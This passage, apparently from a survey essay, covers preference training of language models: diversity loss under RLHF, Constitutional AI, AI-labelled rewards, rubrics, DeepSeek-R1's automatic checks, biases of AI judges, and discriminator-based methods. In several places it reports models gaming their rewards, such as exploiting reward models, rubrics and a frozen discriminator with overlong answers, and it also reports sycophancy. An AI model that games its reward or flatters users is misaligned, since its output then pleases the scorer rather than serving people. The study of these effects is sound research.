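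When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a fair comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same request share a subject and a format, which can raise their scores. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting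 for the shared subject and format. Nobody collected answers from people for comparison, and people might also repeat each other.

They also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river, 13.6% used the weaver, and the rest used many other images. Answers about time were also among the least varied of those for the 12 subjects they tried.

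Neither study shows whether human preference caused the convergence. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or text copied from other models as possible causes, and note that developers keep the details of their training secret.

### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and the reference model writes each half the time. A single Bradley-Terry reward model gives A a reward 0.41 higher. The RLHF target is then:

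| β | Share of answer A | Share of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

At β = 0.05, someone who prefers B would see it about once in 3,300 answers. As a proof of concept for this worry, Karouzos and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues, who showed that RLHF with one reward can amplify a majority's preference until it dominates almost completely.

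A 60% preference for answer A can reflect different kinds of disagreement. Every rater might find the two answers nearly equal and choose A slightly more often, or 60% of raters might always choose A and 40% always choose B. Both cases give the reward model the same counts, so the fitted reward is the same. If the trained model then produces A, raters in the first case lose little, but 40% of those in the second get the answer they would reject every time.

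If the model wrote B more often at random, users who prefer B would still often get A, and fewer users overall would get the answer they prefer. When 60% of users prefer A and the model writes A 60% of the time, a user gets the preferred answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 60% if the model always writes A. Doing better than 60% requires information about the individual user.

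Real disagreement of this kind is common in open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each example, and opinions often split. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

The votes come from a small and particular group of people. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors also wrote some of the prompts, so they influenced which subjects the model learned about. OpenAI's summary raters followed a list of criteria, so their comparisons also reflected the developers' idea of a good summary. Other reward models have learned from Stack Exchange voters or ChatGPT users, and each of these groups would choose differently between the same two outputs.

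To test whose views language models express, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of people in the United States. They found that recent models trained on human feedback tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden.

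That figure looks like the bottom row of the table, where a majority preference has become nearly unanimous. It does not show that the raters held the view, because the model's pretraining text and demonstrations also contain opinions. Another possible explanation is not political. A model that can't choose at random will look partisan in any poll, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when tuned models were asked to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option.

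Developers could train a reward model for each group, or give one reward model some information about the rater. Either way, finding out what a new user wants is difficult. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to question users before helping them with a medical reasoning task. Although the training was meant to tailor help to individuals, the model asked eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order. It asked both a doctor who wanted clinical depth and an artist who wanted analogies about hands-on checking, storytelling and avoiding errors.

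### When narrowing is an improvement

Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap wants a good answer, not a random sample of what people have written about taps. Much of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, digressions and text that ignores the request, and on this view preference training is working as intended when it removes them.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety came from removing errors by comparing variety among all answers with variety among correct ones. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when they counted correct programs alone, so most of it came from removing errors. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83% remained, so the models had mostly dropped acceptable answers. Karouzos and colleagues also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) for the finding that preference-tuned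 models keep more variety among their high-quality outputs.

The two aims conflict when models write stories. The effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 for the base Olmo model to about 2.6 for both tuned models, Think and Instruct. An AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a person who wants only one story is better off with a tuned model.

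*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. A magazine editor who received a thousand of those stories would be dissatisfied, but a rater comparing two answers can't detect the loss of variety because they don't see what everyone else is getting. Developers who want variety would have to reward sets of answers instead of single ones.

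### How much variety can be recovered

Raising the sampling temperature adds little variety to the output of a model that has narrowed severely. In the experiment on choosing evenly among options, the favourite sometimes scored more than 14 units above the alternatives on a logarithmic scale. That gap makes it over a million times as likely as another option at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 times as likely at a temperature of 2.

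*Verbalized Sampling* exploits the same models' ability to describe the distribution that they failed to sample from. It prompts them for five responses and their probabilities. The researchers reason that a narrowed model answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but answers a request for a distribution with a typical distribution, which contains several jokes. For poems, stories and jokes, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as a direct request.

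People also rated the variety of pairs of outputs, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very different:

| Task | One response requested | Five responses requested | Five responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five at once. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

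The researchers also followed one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, through its training. With a direct request, its variety score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after DPO. With the new prompt, the DPO model scored about 15%, or two thirds of the base model's score. Preference training had therefore changed what the model wrote by default more than what it could write.

Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone. The change they tested, stopping Think from reasoning before it answered, left its variety as low as before and made it less accurate, but they did not try asking for several answers.

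Recovering variety by prompting a model for five candidates takes longer than having it write one. Smaller models sometimes write worse when they have to produce five, and the user has to know to ask for them.

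## Where AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks have replaced human raters

OpenAI's raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and reward models trained on raters' comparisons still learned their mistakes. By the end of 2022, the year InstructGPT came out, developers were already trying other judges. If those judges have since taken over, premise 3 describes only a few years of language model history. Premise 4 could then hold only where people's choices reach the model in another way.

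### Written principles

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking anyone which answers were harmful. Their previous assistant had learned from human comparisons and often refused to discuss controversial questions, because crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced the crowd workers' labels for harm with about ten principles in plain English. The method has two stages, the first of which produces examples for fine-tuning:

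1. An assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful, but not to be harmless, answers a prompt that a crowd worker wrote to provoke bad behaviour.
2. The assistant criticises its own answer according to one principle, drawn at random, and rewrites it. It does this several times with different principles.
3. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, while the revision calls this an invasion of privacy and advises against it.

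The second stage is RLHF, but a language model replaces the human raters for harm. The model reads a principle and chooses which of two answers to a harmful prompt fits it better. The developers then train one reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowd workers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human comparisons alone. But these workers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the people who labelled the other models' training data had rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a change of standard. That still favours the method, because developers can change a principle by editing a sentence, whereas changing the standard for human raters means collecting new labels.

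People still wrote the principles, the provocative prompts and a few worked examples. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. People also supplied every comparison for helpfulness, including those used to train the assistant that wrote the first drafts. Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, whereas anyone can read a short list of principles. However, readers of the list still have to guess how the judge will apply it.

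### AI labels against human labels

A fair test of premise 4 would replace the raters with another judge and leave everything else alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came close to this. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took existing sets of human comparisons, including OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, and had the largest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, label the pairs again. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2. People judged the results:

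| Human evaluators' verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 63% | 64% |
| Reply judged harmless (fine-tuned model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The generator trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies against the one trained on human labels, so evaluators had no clear preference. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. When they read the summaries themselves, they noticed that the generator trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, where the other did not. The generator trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind ranking of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage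 or coherence.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. During training, the smallest PaLM 2 judged each new answer by giving a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted average of those scores. People preferred the resulting generator's summaries 74% of the time over the fine-tuned model's and 60% of the time over those from a generator whose reward model had learned from the same judge's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the judge's information and becomes outdated as the generator changes, and that direct scoring avoids both problems.

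For helpful replies, the same saved model served as both the judge and the untrained generator, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. It had no larger model to learn from, so it was apparently more reliable at picking out a better reply than at writing one.

### Rubrics

A judge that gives a mark out of ten has to decide for itself what deserves a ten. A rubric lists the criteria, usually a different list for each prompt, and a language model checks the answer against them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

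reward = (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of common mistakes 0.9. With those weights, an invented rubric for the question about a dripping tap might work out as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off the water first | 1.0 | Yes | No |
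| Replaces the washer | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the tools needed | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions taps that have no washer | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids advice that could crack the fitting | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Following answer B would flood the kitchen, yet both answers earn the same reward. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle, and they got better results overall when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score out of ten.

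Their generator was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
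| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer to the plain mark raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric raised it by another 4.2. Whether a person or a machine wrote the rubric made little difference, as long as the machine had a reference answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than marking against a reference, but it scored 32.0% against 31.7%. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favours models trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, their best rubric method beat the plain mark by a smaller margin, 7% in relative terms.

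With rubrics, experts write down what a good answer contains, or write a reference answer from which a model extracts the criteria, instead of choosing between finished answers. Some researchers also use comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes earlier methods that turn a person's preferences into criteria for a judge to apply.

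In other systems, the standard comes from larger models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained to apply rubrics, using an automatic check that compares its scores with the median score from several leading language models. For matters of opinion, this check only measures whether the judge agrees with other models.

A generator can exploit a rubric, just as it can exploit a reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that higher rubric scores may not mean better answers if the rubric is incomplete or the judge makes mistakes. *DR Tulu* (2025), which uses rubrics to train a model that searches for sources and writes long answers, argues that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases. The two views are compatible. Confident wording is less likely to sway a judge that is checking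 whether an answer mentions the water supply, but the generator can still neglect whatever the rubric omits.

### Automatic checks and DeepSeek-R1

A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, relied mainly on such rewards to train its reasoning model R1. It began with R1-Zero, an experiment that applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with no demonstrations or human comparisons (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

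The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same question. The generator writes 16 answers, and each answer's push up or down is:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Ignoring format, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they all match the average and the generator learns nothing from the question.

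During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. People would have needed about 44,000 hours to mark them at half a minute per answer.

DeepSeek decided against using a reward model for reasoning tasks, although one could have scored that many answers too. It had seen generators exploit neural reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. The KL penalty in this run was weak, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest generator every 400 steps, so the penalty did not hold the generator near its starting point. Drifting that far would invite overoptimization with a frozen reward model, but an automatic check of whether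 a sum is correct stays accurate however far the generator drifts.

R1-Zero was hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. Its training had also done little for writing or general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, starting again from the pretrained model:

| Stage | Training signal | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | Thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten to be readable | Rewrote some solutions as models for the rest, then checked the machine's versions |
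| First reinforcement learning | Checks on correctness, format and language | Problems with known answers |
| Second fine-tuning | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Checked outputs for accuracy |
| Second reinforcement learning | Checks for reasoning; reward models for general requests | Prompts from users who had agreed to share them, and safety guidelines |

The language check rewarded the model for writing a larger share of its words in the intended language. It slightly lowered the model's accuracy, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. DeepSeek could therefore train the model toward a human preference by using a formula, without anyone rating answers.

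DeepSeek used preference reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek's own chat model, V3, took the place of human raters and compared the answers in each pair four times. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which V3's judgments clearly favoured one answer. It trained a second reward model, for safety, on answers labelled safe or unsafe.

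Test scores before and after each reinforcement learning stage show how different the two kinds of reward were:

| Test | First stage, mainly checks | Second stage, checks and reward models |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

Automatic checks improved the maths scores but did little for the chat scores, while the second stage, which added preference rewards, did the opposite. This is good evidence that preference rewards still did something that checks could not. The size of the gain is less certain because language models judge both chat tests, and the reward model had learned from similar judgements. DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's format when it asked V3 to compare answers. The second stage also changed the mix of prompts, which may explain some of the gain.

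*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that preference rewards were feasible for R1 only after earlier training stages had made its reasoning solid. This resembles the order in the claim, where an automatic judge comes first and preferences come later. But R1's automatic judge checked correctness, and the model could write before either stage began. DeepSeek did not report trying the reverse order.

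Automatic checks also limit which tasks a model can train on. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. For tasks such as writing, where DeepSeek says a reliable reward is hard to build, it used human-annotated examples and kept the reinforcement learning short.

### Recipes since R1

DeepSeek's later work separates the rewards further. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialist models for different domains, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO on prompts and rewards chosen for that domain. It then replaced the stage in which one model had trained on a mixture of rewards with on-policy distillation. In this method, a single student model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them, so any judge affects the final model indirectly, through the specialists.

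DeepSeek also gave V4 three levels of reasoning effort, partly by using different length penalties during reinforcement learning. The developer now sets answer length, which used to be an accidental effect of reward models.

For many tasks, a program can check only part of what makes an answer good, so developers combine different kinds of judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found the combination better than either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise false steps in a mathematical argument, which a check on the final answer would miss. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may still want to reward style, consistency or length when a program can check the answer, but that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality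 of the judge.

Developers still use preference training. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that research had repeatedly shown that developers who want the best performance can't easily do without RLHF or related methods. That research followed many papers, published after ChatGPT appeared, that claimed to approximate RLHF with a little fine-tuning. The related methods can include training on an AI judge's choices, so we can't tell from this how many human raters remain.

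Nobody outside the closed laboratories can say how much of their most capable models' training still depends on people comparing two answers. These laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose little about their current rewards. OpenAI named some of GPT-4o's reward signals only after an update made the model sycophantic. DeepSeek's published training method for R1 is evidence from only one company, and it dates from January 2025.

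### The biases of AI judges

The main objection to calling any of this a replacement for human raters is that AI judges learned their standards from people. A judge trained with RLHF can pass its raters' preferences and mistakes on to the next generator. The assistant that wrote the first drafts in Constitutional AI had been trained this way.

The PaLM 2 judges in Lee and colleagues' experiment had learned to follow instructions but had never been through reinforcement learning. Their labels still trained a generator that people liked as much as one trained on human labels. Apparently, a judge can learn much of raters' preferences from human writing and examples. This broadens the objection to AI judges, because human writing has its own biases. Pretrained models, for instance, already favour typical text.

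Raters' tastes can also spread through the web. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages used to pretrain V3, and R1 started from the same pretrained model. OpenAI's raters may therefore have had a small influence on R1, although they never saw its answers.

How often AI judges agree with people depends on the task and the judge. With the best prompts, Lee and colleagues' largest judge matched human choices 78% of the time for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. For summaries, two smaller judges matched human choices 74% and 63% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. However, the researchers tested the judges' summary choices only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which were probably easier.

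The harm done by an AI judge's errors depends on whether they are random or lean one way, as well as on how many there are. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and an AI judge's labels match theirs except that 10% are flipped at random. The judge then chooses A 74% of the time, and the gap in reward between the answers shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. The generator still learns to prefer A, but less strongly. If the errors all favour one kind of answer, reinforcement learning can amplify them as it amplifies flattery. The judge that matched people 63% of the time still trained a generator whose summaries beat the fine-tuned model's in 68% of comparisons, which suggests that many of its errors cancelled out.

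Position bias is a well-known fault of AI judges, which may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives B a 60% chance when B comes first. Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which in this example gives A a 55% chance. DeepSeek shuffled the order for its four judgements. If developers vary the order, this bias mostly adds noise, since the generator can't control where its answer appears.

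A judge's bias toward longer answers is more dangerous because the generator can learn to score higher by writing more. DeepSeek therefore kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers similar overall in its 66,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues found that training on either human or AI labels made answers longer, so the bias is not unique to AI judges. The generators trained on each type of label still beat the fine-tuned model after an adjustment for length.

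DeepSeek may have introduced another bias by instructing V3, the judge, to write its own answer first and then compare both candidates with it. This should help V3 notice factual errors, but it also makes V3's answer the standard, much as human text is the standard for a discriminator. A candidate that resembled V3's writing might have gained an advantage. DeepSeek did not report testing for this.

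Asking the judge several times has had mixed results. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that voting raised V3's average score on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better answer, from 87.0 to 89.6. Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several sampled explanations made their judge agree with people less.

Lee and colleagues warn that an AI judge's biases could do serious harm in medicine, law and employment, and recommend that trained human experts set the standard there. Developers could also combine many cheap AI labels with a smaller number of careful human ones. Lee and colleagues tried one such mixture and found it no better than human labels alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites newer work proving that human preferences can be recovered from such a mixture under certain conditions, even when the AI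 labels are biased.

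## Discriminators tried again on models that already write well

Text GANs struggled to train generators from scratch. Premise 2 is that a discriminator can also do little to improve a generator that already writes coherently. TextGAIL and SPIN had already provided some evidence against this, though TextGAIL's generator was a small GPT-2 and SPIN had no separate discriminator. Since late 2025, several research groups have trained discriminators alongside much more capable models. Their generators improved, but the reference text often came from another language model, and AI judges did much of the grading.

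### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Developers often want a small model to learn from a larger one when they can see the larger model's answers but not its token probabilities. In that case, they usually fine-tune the small model on those answers. Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research added a discriminator to this process and called the result generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, and their students were open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

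The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. Training uses 200,000 prompts and runs as follows:

1. The teacher answers each prompt.
2. In a warm-up pass through the data, the student imitates the teacher's answers by next-token prediction, while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
3. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
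4. GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.
5. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each containing the teacher's answer and one of the student's. The teacher's answer always counts as the winner.
6. Steps 3 to 5 continue for two more passes through the data.

The discriminator trains on the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model. When Chi and colleagues tried the usual discriminator loss, which compares each answer with a fixed threshold, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 47.9 instead of 48.9. The Bradley-Terry loss may work better because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the discriminator doesn't need a single threshold that suits both a recipe and a proof.

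To produce these scores, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each of 500 test prompts, then marked that answer and the student's. A score of 50 seems to mean equal marks. The teacher scored 51.7, and the students scored:

| Student | Before training | Imitation only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
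| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

On each of three other sets of prompts, GAD raised every student's score, while imitation sometimes lowered scores. For three of the students, people also compared the GAD version's answers with those of the original model and the imitation-only version. In almost all of these comparisons, the GAD version won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

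The largest student outscored its teacher, although its training rewarded it only for resembling the teacher. GPT-4o's scores must therefore partly reflect something other than resemblance, and length is an obvious candidate. The largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329. GAD lengthened the 7-billion-parameter student's answers from 345 tokens to 414, whereas imitation shortened them to 320. A perfect discriminator would have penalised answers a quarter longer than the teacher's, so GAD's discriminator was noticeably imperfect. The human evaluators may also have liked the extra length.

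In theory, imitation and adversarial training both stop when the student matches the teacher. But a small student can't match a much larger teacher, so the two methods leave different errors. Chi and colleagues illustrated this with a teacher that produced the digits 0 to 9 in a pattern with several peaks, and a student that could form only one peak. Imitation spread the student's output over all the digits, while GAD concentrated it on a part of the pattern that the student could reproduce. Something similar may have happened with real answers. The imitation-only student shared more word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, but it scored lower. A student that reproduces part of the teacher's output well suits a user who wants one good answer, but its answers may be less varied, which the researchers did not report measuring.

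### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

GAD depends on keeping the student and the discriminator evenly matched. When Chi and colleagues skipped the warm-up for the 7-billion-parameter student, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. They think the discriminator could at first tell the student's answers from the teacher's too easily. Text GANs had a more severe form of this problem when their generators wrote gibberish. Evidently a fluent chat model can have it too if its teacher is much better.

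Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the student's score more, because the untrained discriminator gave it little useful feedback. The student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 that imitation alone achieved. The 3-billion-parameter student also did worse with a larger discriminator, scoring 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one and 48.9 with one its own size. This result is evidence against Kutalev and Markoff's argument, based on experience with GANs, that a preference model should be larger than its generator.

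The most useful comparison for RLHF is between a frozen discriminator and a co-trained one. For the frozen version, the researchers trained a student by imitation, collected its answers, and trained a discriminator for two passes through the data to tell them from the teacher's. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, training stayed stable to the end.

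A frozen discriminator has learned only how the teacher's answers differ from those of one student. If that student's answers were usually a little too short, the discriminator might score longer answers higher without ever learning that 1,300 tokens is too long. A co-trained discriminator would soon be trained on overlong answers labelled as losers, and would learn to score them lower. The KL penalty could have slowed the drift, but Chi and colleagues used a weight of only 0.001.

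A frozen reward model wouldn't necessarily fail as quickly, because raters' preferences don't change with the generator as a discriminator's ideal score does. But updating a reward model takes new comparisons from raters, while GAD can reuse the same teacher answers for every update because it always treats them as better than the generator's. The discriminator's main practical advantage over a reward model trained on human choices is that it is easier to keep up to date.

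### Pairs, ties and old mistakes

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, wanted to train models to reason about tasks that a program can't check. Their method, relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO), needs only questions and expert answers. One language model serves as both generator and discriminator. The generator reasons about a question and answers it. The discriminator reads the question with both the expert's and the generator's answers, reasons in writing, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The researchers call the discriminator a critic, but it is unrelated to the critic in actor-critic methods.

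Both parts learn by reinforcement learning. On the mathematical tasks, the rewards were:

| Discriminator's verdict | Discriminator's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is the expert's | 1 | 0 |
| The generator's answer is the expert's | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The discriminator therefore earns most by declaring a tie whenever it has less than a 55% chance of picking correctly.

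Cai and colleagues first tried showing the discriminator one answer at a time. As the generator approached the expert's level, the discriminator had nothing to compare each answer with and drifted towards guessing, which made the generator's rewards erratic. Showing a pair of answers gives the discriminator a fixed point of comparison. Allowing ties helps when the two answers are equally good, because a forced choice would still be a guess.

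Suppose the generator writes 16 answers that are all as good as the expert's. Under a forced choice, about eight would get a reward of 1 and eight would get 0, so GRPO would arbitrarily make half of them more probable and half less probable. If the discriminator rates all 16 as ties, every answer gets 0.6 and GRPO leaves the generator unchanged. In practice, ties settled at about 70% of the discriminator's verdicts.

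To measure what each part of the method contributes, the researchers removed one at a time and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a set of varied mathematical problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the two parts | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time | 36.9% |
| No written reasoning by the discriminator | 35.9% |
| No store of past answers | 35.4% |

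Imitating the expert answers gave 35.7%, so the last two versions gained almost nothing from adversarial training. Without written reasoning, the discriminator rated everything a tie, so the generator had nothing to learn from.

Half of the discriminator's training pairs come from the current generator and half from the store of answers produced earlier in the run. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the generator cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to each one after the discriminator had forgotten it. After about 300 steps, the discriminator's rewards began to swing violently, and eventually it rated every comparison a tie. A discriminator trained only on the latest outputs can therefore still be exploited, though more slowly than a frozen one.

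The researchers tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to make 24 from four numbers, as in 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)), and the expert answers came from GPT-5. For DeepMath, the expert answer was the known final answer. For poetry, the researchers took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a request for each one that the poem might have answered. GPT-5 then judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

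| Training | Countdown accuracy (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath accuracy (7 billion) | Poems preferred to the original (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitation | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO, expert always wins | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the model's own probabilities | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an automatic check | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not possible |

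Repeated DPO resembles SPIN because it always treats the expert's answer as better than the model's own. It did no better than imitation on any of these three tasks, so the discriminator's labels were not enough by themselves. The fourth method rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. It also uses reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs, but it barely improved the poems. This suggests that RARO's gain in poetry came from the discriminator and not from reinforcement learning alone.

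The discriminator is more similar to the automatic check than it seems, although the mathematical results look most impressive when the two are compared. On DeepMath, every pair given to the discriminator included the correct answer. When the generator gave the same answer, the two were indistinguishable, so a tie was the best verdict. When the answers differed, the discriminator only had to work out which was right, which is close to what the automatic check does when it compares an answer with a known one.

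The discriminator was useful even without the expert's answer. Cai and colleagues had the trained 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the discriminator to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% with a single answer to 68.4%, so training to recognise an expert's answers had taught the model a good deal about which of its own answers were correct.

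Poetry is the better test of premise 2, because the reference poems were written by humans and no automatic check was available. Training was also least stable on poetry. The rewards of both parts and the quality of the poems swung up and down, although the trend was upward. RARO was moderately slower than training with an automatic check. Each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and Countdown also needed more steps.

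### Correct answers that look human

RARO and GAD use a discriminator instead of a check on correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use both. They call their method verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL). An output that fails the check earns nothing, and an output that passes earns the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the demonstrations:

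reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) × D(output)

The first test of VARL was bug fixing. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received a faulty program from a coding competition, with instructions to correct it without rewriting it from scratch. The reference text was the programmer's own fix. Training on the unit tests alone made the model more accurate, but it rewrote whole programs despite the instructions. VARL raised accuracy about as much, from 50% to 65%, and kept the edits close in size to the human ones.

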